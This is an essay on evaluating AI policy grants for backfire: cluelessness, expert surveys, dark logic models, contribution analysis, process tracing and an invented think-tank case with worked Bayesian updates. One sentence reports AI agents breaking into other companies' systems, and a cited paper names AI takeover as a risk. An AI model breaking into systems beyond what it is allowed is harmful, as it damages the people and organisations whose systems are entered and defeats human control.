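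In "Heuristics for Clueless Agents" (2020), David Thorstad and Mogensen argued that ordinary decision-makers can rationally follow simple rules that ignore some or all long-run effects. A donor following such a rule would ask whether a law would get companies to report dangerous incidents quickly, without trying to work out its effect on the next thousand years. This makes evaluation possible, but the donor has to trust that better incident reports will also help in the long run.

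Greaves has been more sympathetic to the opposite response, which is to choose work aimed directly at the long-run future, such as preventing extinction, because its long-run effects are easier to predict than those of a malaria charity. This seems right to most people in the field for technical work that makes extinction less likely. It helps much less with a policy that also changes who holds power, because that change can last as long as the reduction in risk.

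None of these replies removes the uncertainty, but cluelessness isn't a reason for caution either. A donor who can't tell whether a grant would help in the long run also can't tell whether refusing it would help.

### What experts think about the sign of policy goals

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, is the largest attempt to collect expert opinion on AI governance goals. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it thought knew the subject from the standpoint of humanity's long-run future, and 107 replied. Respondents described their main plan for safely getting through the development of very powerful AI, then said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals and suggested others. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when AI powerful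 enough to transform society would arrive.

MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced the survey without including the answers. They put a summary in an online folder with a policy on sharing its contents, and at first readers had to request access. The announcement therefore doesn't show how many people thought any of the 53 goals would be harmful, the figure a donor worried about backfire would most want to see. It was also uncertain whether publishing the survey would itself help or harm. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed.

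*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is also old. Its organisers finished collecting answers around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, only weeks after the United States introduced its main chip controls. One of them, replying to a reader, said that later events had opened new opportunities for policy and that the report might now seem to have odd omissions. A follow-up was only a possibility. Since then, three states have passed frontier safety laws, AI super PACs have spent heavily on elections, and AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. Respondents who favoured or feared a goal in 2022 were guessing at reactions that are now partly known.

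Experts agree much more about what companies should do. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023 about 50 safety practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and allowing outside audits. On average, 85.2% agreed that companies should adopt a given practice and 4.6% disagreed. But the survey did not cover the side effects of campaigning to make the practices compulsory. Someone could want every company to undergo audits and still expect an audit law to favor the largest ones.

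People disagree about policy goals partly because they disagree about which danger matters most. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, considers three severe risks: a takeover by AI systems, wars caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power. The paper argues that the best policy objectives depend heavily on a person's overall view of how to get through the transition to powerful AI.

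The economist Tyler Cowen's response to Muehlhauser's list shows how widely informed people can disagree. Muehlhauser wanted advanced chips to carry security features that would help governments check compliance with AI rules. Cowen called this "a proposal for a complete surveillance society" and predicted that it would drive a lot of activity underground. He accepted some of the other ideas if officials applied them liberally. A donor would learn more from knowing why such opinions differ, and whether any evidence could settle the disagreement, than from averaging them.

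### The cost of doing nothing

Evaluators usually compare an effort with what would have happened without it, so inaction gets a value of zero. This can make inaction look safe, even though things may turn out badly without the effort. When CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035, more than 80% expected its governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up. These forecasts don't show whether any particular law would help, but they are a reason to doubt that inaction is harmless.

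A donor who refuses the invented grant at 60% loses 4 on average, as much as one who funds a grant worth −4. People seldom treat the two mistakes alike, because critics can point to a grant that went wrong but not to a good law that nobody proposed. Donors who fear blame will therefore refuse too many grants. Suppose a donor could make ten grants like the one at 60%, each with an 8% chance of causing a bad change. If the grants are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one will do harm. A donor determined never to cause harm would refuse all ten and give up an expected gain of 40.

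Fear of backfire can also change who does the work. Suppose five careful advocates each do work worth +4 and five careless ones each do work worth −2, for a total of +10. If warnings about backfire persuade the careful ones to leave and the careless ones ignore them, the total falls to −10. Nobody has measured whether this happens in AI policy, but people who worry about doing harm are probably more careful than people who don't. Schmied also sees the opposite danger, that overconfidence in the field may have created a bias towards action. Some people may be too cautious and others too confident, so a warning to the whole field may be less useful than advice to a particular group about a particular plan.

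Some writers look for measures that would be worthwhile however dangerous AI turns out to be. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research. They are less sure how much this will speed up AI progress or create severe risks, but still think some preparation is justified. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should build strong regulators with flexible powers and access to information, so that they can respond to whatever happens. It argues that this would burden AI companies only negligibly. It also argues that the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict a technology before its dangers are certain, gives little guidance on what to regulate.

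Flexible powers create the danger that Karnofsky described, and two administrations have already used the chip controls for different ends. A power to collect information carries less of this risk than a power to block or approve models, because a hostile official can do less damage with an incident report. Collecting information is also close to what a donor who doesn't know whether stronger rules help or harm would want to fund, provided that someone uses the information.

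Holding back makes the most sense when an action would be hard to undo, a single group could take it alone, and waiting would do little harm. The case for it is much weaker once legislators have started work. If Congress is already drafting a bill to override state AI laws, a safety group that stays away for fear of making things worse still affects the result, because the people writing the bill will hear more from companies and less from anyone worried about catastrophic risk.

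## Building harm into impact evaluations

A safety group that stays involved in a bill needs a way to tell whether its work is making things worse. An impact evaluation is a study of the difference a project made. Evaluators usually start from the project's theory of change, a written account of the steps by which the work should lead to its goal, and check whether those steps happened. If they follow only those steps, they can miss harm, because it often happens outside them.

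Public health researchers have dealt with interventions that backfire for longer than AI policy groups have. The Young People's Development Programme in England gave mentoring, arts and extra teaching to teenagers whom teachers and social workers considered at risk, partly to reduce teenage pregnancy. Evaluators compared 27 programme sites with 27 similar areas and found nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls on the programme. They hadn't assigned teenagers at random and had lost touch with many of them, so the true difference could be much smaller. They still concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful. But they hadn't theorised in advance how it might do harm, so they hadn't collected the data that could explain the result.

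Later interviews suggested that local organisers' recruitment targets were part of the explanation. Some organisers met their targets by having schools send pupils to the programme instead of to lessons, and the pupils may then have felt singled out as troublemakers. A think tank whose funder counts citations is under similar pressure, and may write its findings in the form officials most like to quote.

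### Dark logic models

In 2015, Chris Bonell, who led the youth evaluation, and colleagues proposed that evaluators write a second model of how the project could do harm, alongside the theory of change. They called it a dark logic model. In policy work, "harm pathway" is a plainer name for the same thing.

Evaluators have since used the method in real trials. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of a community alcohol programme, describes how its evaluators listed possible harms under five headings before collecting results. They then examined each harm in one of the three ways that Bonell and colleagues recommend:

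- **Look at how people will respond to the rules and incentives around the project.** The youth programme's recruitment targets are an example.
- **Compare the project with similar ones, including some that did harm.** A think tank could look at how lawmakers used earlier reports on the same subject.
- **Ask people who know the local conditions.** For a policy report, that might mean former congressional staff, who know how an office picks out the lines it wants.

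Few evaluators do any of this. Of 43 British public health evaluations that one large research programme had funded by April 2014, 14 had plans that didn't mention harm, and only one had a plan that included studying how harm might come about.

A harm pathway should also cover effects on outcomes outside the project's goals. Stratil et al. (2024) give the example of wells in Bangladesh, which reduced deaths from diarrhoea by replacing polluted surface water but exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful levels of arsenic. An evaluator who measured only diarrhoea would have missed this harm and judged the wells a success.

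AI policy groups often state their assumptions without adding a harm pathway. For instance, Whittlestone explains that efforts to raise political interest in AI safety depend on the assumption that some important groups would care more if they had better information, which she calls reasonable within limits. A harm pathway would add what else those groups might do with the information, such as deciding to build the technology first.

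### Why policy work resists standard measures

The youth evaluators could at least compare areas with and without the programme, but evaluators of advocacy aimed at Congress have no equivalent comparison, because there is only one Congress and they can't see how the same year would have gone without the advocacy.

In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, then at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, explain why advocacy is hard to evaluate. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Both lasted many years and had plenty of money, skilled organisers and business allies. Health care reform passed in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck, so a funder who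 copied the winning campaign's methods could easily learn the wrong lesson.

Opponents also adapt to tactics, and mass phone calls to Congress stopped working once everyone made them. Teles and Schmitt also warn that an early, little-noticed victory can mobilise the other side, and that a modest law can persuade politicians that they have dealt with a problem. A state law that a group lists as an interim achievement may therefore have made its final goal harder to reach.

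They advise relying on trained judgement instead of fixed measures, and judging a funder's whole set of grants over as long a period as possible. They would have funders back many different approaches and accept many failures in return for a few notable successes. They also suggest evaluating the organisation, especially its ability to adapt when conditions change, more than the project.

This has the same weakness as hits-based giving, since harmful projects offset the successes, and someone has to look at individual projects to find the harmful ones. An evaluator who replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agreed that advocacy is hard to evaluate, but said evaluators can help advocates state their assumptions in advance and later work out which one was wrong. This is a more modest aim than measuring total impact, and it works well for harm pathways.

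### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis for cases where an experiment isn't practical. His short guide, *Contribution Analysis* (ILAC, 2008), describes the method in six steps.

1. Decide exactly which question about cause and effect to answer, and how confident the answer needs to be.
2. Write the theory of change, with the assumptions and risks at each step and the other things that could produce the same result.
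3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Put together an account of what the project contributed, and find its weakest links.
5. Collect new evidence about those links.
6. Revise the account, and repeat if it is still weak.

Mayne thinks an evaluator can reasonably conclude that a project made a difference if the project followed its plan, the expected steps occurred, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. He also advises evaluators to find out how many people dispute the theory of change. If informed people hold a rival theory, the evaluator should test both where they differ. This advice suits AI policy, where one expert may expect a report to calm officials while another expects it to alarm them.

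Mayne uses "risk" to mean something that breaks the chain, so that the benefit doesn't arrive. If officials read a report and conclude the opposite of what its authors intended, that failure has a further chain of effects, which the evaluator has to follow through the same six steps.

### Process tracing

Contribution analysis doesn't specify which evidence is strong. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) fills this gap with process tracing, a method political scientists use to explain single events. The evaluator considers how likely a piece of evidence would be if the project had caused the result, and how likely it would be if something else had. The further apart the two probabilities are, the more the evidence should change the evaluator's confidence that the project caused the result. The method has four tests.

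A hoop test looks for evidence that should exist if the explanation is true, so failing it counts heavily against the explanation. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that almost nothing else could explain, so passing it strongly supports the explanation, but failing it does little to weaken it. Passing a doubly decisive test strongly supports the explanation, and failing it counts heavily against it. A straw-in-the-wind test provides only weak evidence, whatever the result.

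The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* uses process tracing to examine whether one of the bank's studies, much like a think-tank report, had shaped a country's policy reforms. At a minimum, the evaluators needed to find some overlap between the study and the reforms. They hoped to find distinctive wording that had appeared in the study first and nowhere else. They found that the head of state had cited the bank in an official speech and had described in detail some of the problems it had identified.

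At first, the evidence suggested that a domestic think tank had influenced the reforms more than the bank had. The evaluators then learned that bank officials had been meeting with the think tank monthly. They compared successive drafts and showed that many ideas in the think tank's report had appeared in the bank's early drafts but not in the think tank's earlier work. An AI policy report could influence a bill through another group in the same way, and an evaluator who checked only the bill's citations would miss that influence.

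The evaluators never managed to interview the national officials involved, so part of their account rests on indirect evidence. A more basic limit, which IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* notes, is that process tracing can explain how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. An evaluator can use it to learn whether a report strengthened a bill, but would still need to judge separately how much that mattered and what good the report did elsewhere.

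### An invented case: a report on Chinese AI

Suppose an American think tank plans a report on how far Chinese AI developers are behind American ones. Its researchers estimate the gap at six months and find that Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips. They want Congress to require better protection against the theft of AI models, and they hope an accurate figure will calm officials who think China is about to win.

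The theory of change has four steps. The think tank publishes the estimate. Congressional staff read it and drop exaggerated beliefs about China. A committee then writes a security bill based on the findings. Finally, companies protect their models better, which makes the models less likely to be stolen or to escape.

The harm pathway starts from the same publication. Companies have used this kind of race framing against safety rules, so the think tank has good reason to expect them to use the publication that way.

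| Harmful step | Early warning sign | Finding that stops or changes the work | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters and lawmakers quote the six-month figure without the finding about chips | Headlines that mention only the gap | More than half of the first 20 articles leave out the chips: issue a correction and stop using the figure in publicity | An outside media analyst |
| Opponents of safety rules use the figure to argue that testing costs America its lead | The figure appears in a lobbying letter or advertisement | Three such groups use it within a month: publish a rebuttal and pause public briefings | The same media analyst |
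| A race-minded bill to waive safety tests gains support | A sponsor quotes the report | The evaluator thinks it more than 60% likely that the report strengthened the bill: suspend the planned follow-up report | A former congressional lawyer who had no part in the report |
| Companies shorten their tests, and Chinese officials respond by speeding up | A company or Chinese ministry cites the bill | Either one does so: the funder stops paying for similar reports until it has reviewed them | Two China specialists from other institutions |

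The people who wrote the report shouldn't decide whether it has crossed one of these thresholds, since they have the most to lose. The think tank's board could decide instead, using a written finding from the person who did the check. The board should also agree to the thresholds before publication. Otherwise, if 12 of the first 20 articles left out the chips, someone would be tempted to say the real limit was 15.

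Nobody can withdraw a published figure from circulation. The later responses in the table mostly limit further harm, so the think tank has the most control before it publishes.

### Tests before launch

The think tank could first try its summary on people likely to misuse it. Suppose it recruits 1,200 voters who already believe that America must beat China, and randomly divides them into three groups of 400. One group reads nothing, one reads the draft summary and one reads a version that puts the finding about chips first. The think tank then asks everyone whether companies should be allowed to skip safety tests. Among those who read nothing, 40% say yes, compared with 52% of those who read the draft and 42% of those who read the new version.

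With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points, so the draft's 12-point effect is probably real and the think tank should use the new version. But the two-point difference doesn't show that the new version is harmless. If it really raised support by five points, a trial of this size would show a gap of more than seven points less than a third of the time.

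Voters are also a poor substitute for the people who write bills. The think tank could ask a former aide to a senator who favours racing to draft the speech the senator would give about the report. If the aide can write a persuasive speech against safety tests using only accurate quotations from the report, the authors will know which sentences to change.

Review by critics takes few resources, but it is useful only if the critics really disagree. The think tank could choose a reviewer who thinks the report shouldn't be published and ask them to mark the most likely step in the harm pathway and add any missing steps. It could then reply in writing to each point.

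The people a report could hurt may see harms that neither its authors nor their critics considered. In this case, they would include Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories, who may face more suspicion after an alarming report, and researchers in China who argue for safety rules. Small AI developers could explain what new security rules would cost them. Some of these people would have their own reasons to weaken the report, so the authors should weigh their advice but need not accept all of it.

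Each of these tests would take a few weeks at most. If a committee is about to vote, the authors may have time only for the aide's speech and one hostile reviewer, but those two would probably catch the worst mistakes.

### Tracking opponents afterwards

The media analyst counts how often groups that oppose safety rules mention the gap with China in letters, testimony and advertisements. The count should begin at least three months before publication and continue afterward, because without the earlier figures nobody can tell whether the number of mentions changed.

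Even a large increase may have another cause. Suppose that mentions of Chinese AI rise from 20 a month to 50 after the report comes out. Meanwhile, the same groups' mentions of other Chinese technology, which the report didn't cover, rise from 20 to 40. Something else was probably drawing attention to China, such as a summit or a trade dispute. At most, about ten of the 30 extra mentions seem due to the report, and a new Chinese model could account for those.

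The evaluator should also watch for new opponents and for changes in what opponents ask for. A trade group that moves from opposing one bill to demanding a federal override of all state AI laws has become a greater threat to the think tank's goals, even if it never mentions the report. The evaluator should record unplanned benefits as well. *Evaluating unintended consequences* counts positive spillovers as unintended consequences, and an evaluator who records only unexpected harm will make projects look worse than they were.

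### One update with numbers

Two months after publication, a senator introduces a bill that would waive safety tests for companies competing with China, and quotes the report in the launch speech. The former congressional lawyer now has to judge whether the report strengthened the bill, either by supplying its argument or winning it votes.

She begins at 50%, because she has no reason yet to lean either way. She then estimates a 60% chance that the senator would quote the report if it had strengthened the bill. If he had already won the necessary support, he might still have wanted a respectable source, so she puts the chance at 30%. The quotation is therefore twice as likely if the report strengthened the bill.

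Her new estimate is the chance that the report strengthened the bill and the senator quoted it, divided by the total chance that he quoted it:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 67%

That passes the 60% threshold, so the board suspends the follow-up report. The result depends on her starting point. Had she started at 20%, she would have reached only 33% after reading the same quotation, and from 80% she would have reached 89%. She should therefore record her starting point before she sees the evidence, and ask someone with a different view to do the same.

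Other evidence could move the estimate much further. The table uses invented probabilities to show how each of the four tests would change a starting estimate of 50%.

| Test | What the lawyer looks for | Chance of finding it if the report strengthened the bill | Chance if it didn't | Estimate if she finds it | Estimate if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Some of the bill's supporters had seen the report before the vote | 98% | 70% | 58% | 6% |
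| Smoking gun | An undecided senator's notes give the report as the reason for a yes vote | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | Complete drafting and voting records credit the report | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Straw in the wind | The sponsor's staff say the report was useful | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

In the invented case, she finds a private vote count showing that the bill already had a majority two months before publication. She thinks this had a 20% chance of turning up if the report mattered and an 80% chance if it didn't. Her estimate that the report mattered falls from 67% to 33%, and the board lets the follow-up go ahead with a rewritten summary. A second senator's speech that repeated the first would barely have changed her estimate, because it wouldn't have been independent evidence.

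The World Bank advises against putting such numbers in a final evaluation report unless the evaluator can meaningfully quantify the likelihoods. It offers a scale of words instead, in which an estimate near 70% becomes "probably". This is reasonable for publication, since nobody measured the 60% and the 30%. The numbers are still useful inside the organisation, where a colleague who thinks the 30% should be 50% can say so and see how much the change matters.

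### Evaluators who depend on the funder

Evaluators usually work for someone with an interest in the result. A consultant hired by a foundation will want another contract from it, and reporting that the foundation's favourite project did harm may not help them get one. Befani and Mayne explain that praise from people with a stake in a project is weak evidence, because those people would probably praise it whether or not it worked.

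Teles and Schmitt observe that advocates have strong reasons to exaggerate their own importance. When the outcome is harmful, this bias may reverse. A think tank that claims credit for a security bill has a strong incentive to deny influencing a bill that weakens testing. An evaluator can guard against this by setting the standard of proof for influence before anyone knows which bills will pass, and by applying it to good and bad results alike.

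Befani identifies a related bias, in which evaluators tend to look for findings that would confirm a theory and put less effort into looking for those whose absence would undermine it. She wants them to search equally hard for both. A think tank could apply this by giving the evaluator equal budgets for investigating the harm pathway and the theory of change.

A funder can make an evaluation more independent by letting an outside panel choose the evaluator and by agreeing in advance to publish the result. The evaluation still wouldn't be fully independent, because in a small field the panel would probably know the people under review.

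### Grantees who don't report failure

Evaluators need grantees to tell them what went wrong. Teles and Schmitt think advocates reveal their difficulties only to people they deeply trust, and outside consultants rarely have that trust. A group that depends on one foundation for most of its income risks its staff's jobs by admitting that a campaign backfired.

Investors who want their money to do social good have the same problem. ImpactAlpha's *Style or substance?* quotes someone at a state-backed development finance institution who struggled to persuade political appointees to publish negative results because "they want to sell a different story". He suggested disclosing trade-offs instead of failures, and a panelist advised investors not to punish funds for honesty.

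The advice about honesty is good, but calling harm a trade-off can hide cases where the work did only harm, such as a report that helped to weaken safety testing and achieved nothing else. A funder could promise that no group will lose its grant just for reporting harm, while making clear that it might for repeating a known mistake. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* recommends bringing grantees and funders together, partly to give them time to build trust. That might make it easier to admit harm, though people may be less candid in front of groups competing for the same money.

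Firetail's *A shield not a sword* revisits Teles and Schmitt's article with them and describes it as a case for evaluation that helps advocates learn. If a foundation uses evaluations mainly to decide whom to stop funding, it will get defensive evaluations.

### Harm that appears years later

Grants usually last a year or two, but a law's effects can take a decade to appear. Teles and Schmitt cite the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which looked like a lasting achievement but was undone over the following years. Airline deregulation, by contrast, survived strong early opposition. An evaluator who stopped a year after each law passed would probably have judged both to be successes.

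Early warning signs can shorten this wait, but they are only proxies for harm. A lobbying letter that quotes a report may have no effect, and a report that nobody quotes may still persuade an important official in private. The funder could set aside a small part of each grant, say 2%, for a second evaluation after three years and a third after ten. It should also keep the original harm pathway and the records of who checked what, because most of the staff will have left by then. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)*, which pairs a logic model with a dark logic model for treating patients at home, predicts that such models will need updating as research and practice change. In AI policy, a three-year-old harm pathway would probably omit at least one important opponent.

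### Opponents who exploit an admission

Opponents can use a published admission of harm. Senator Cruz made a great deal of RAND's role in an executive order, and he would have made even more of an admission by RAND that the order had backfired. Safety groups that evaluate themselves honestly could look worse than industry groups that never evaluate themselves.

Keeping findings of harm private can also backfire. *Incomplete assessments*, an article about how leading medical journals reviewed the response to Covid-19, argues that ignoring the harms of public health measures increases distrust of health authorities. The subject is contested, and the article was written by critics of those reviews. Its argument is still plausible for AI policy, where opponents already accuse safety groups of hiding their motives. A finding of harm that leaked from a confidential evaluation would support that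 accusation much more strongly than one the group had published itself.

Delaying publication is a reasonable compromise in a few cases. If a bill is still before Congress, a think tank could immediately give the evaluation to its funder and an outside reviewer and correct any public errors, then publish the rest after the vote. It should set the publication date in advance so that the next bill doesn't become a reason for further delay.

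### What funders have published

Published evaluations of AI governance work that set out to count harm as well as benefit are hard to find. The best-documented evaluations that funders have published mainly cover what projects achieved.

The European AI & Society Fund (2023), which supports groups working on AI policy in Europe, based its impact report on what its grantees told it in April 2023, shortly before the European Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act. A key finding was that all the grantees had significantly increased their capacity. A report based on grantees' accounts can include harm only if the grantees noticed it and chose to mention it.

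Caribou's *Evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (Caribou Digital, 2022) covers a joint project of MIT and Harvard that ran from 2017 to 2022. The Miami Foundation, one of the initiative's funders, hired Caribou to assess the initiative's impact and how long its effects would last. According to its table of contents, the report also examined how the initiative chose projects and responded to trends. Outside evaluators have less reason than grantees to flatter the work, but one of the funders under review was paying Caribou.

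Most direct claims of harm come from critics' essays, such as Habryka's verdicts on the AI Act and responsible scaling policies. These are useful starting points for a harm pathway, but Habryka didn't trace each step or test his explanation against alternatives.

Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, has faced a more detailed accusation on a different subject, macroeconomic policy. According to its *Macroeconomic Policy*, the foundation made 40 grants in this area worth more than $26 million, and from 2014 to early 2021 it paid for advocacy that stressed the importance of employment. *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy* argues that its grants in 2021 led to looser policy, which contributed to inflation overshooting. The critic lists each link in the argument, including the claims that inflation lowered real wages and encourages populism.

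The list makes the argument easier to test. The weakest link is probably the one from the grants to the policy, because the pandemic had already given governments strong reasons to spend and central banks strong reasons to keep interest rates low. One hoop test would be to check whether officials who changed their minds had any contact with the groups the foundation funded. The foundation has since stopped making grants in this area, but funders close programmes for many reasons, so this is straw-in-the-wind evidence at most.

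The official who oversaw the grants welcomed the criticism and asked whether the critic thought governments could have reduced the risk of inflation without expecting more unemployment. If they couldn't, the harm from inflation has to be weighed against the jobs that looser policy saved. The official and the critic were using different counterfactuals. If the foundation had written down in 2020 what rate of inflation would make it change course, and what rate of unemployment it would accept to avoid that inflation, both sides could have judged the grants by those figures.
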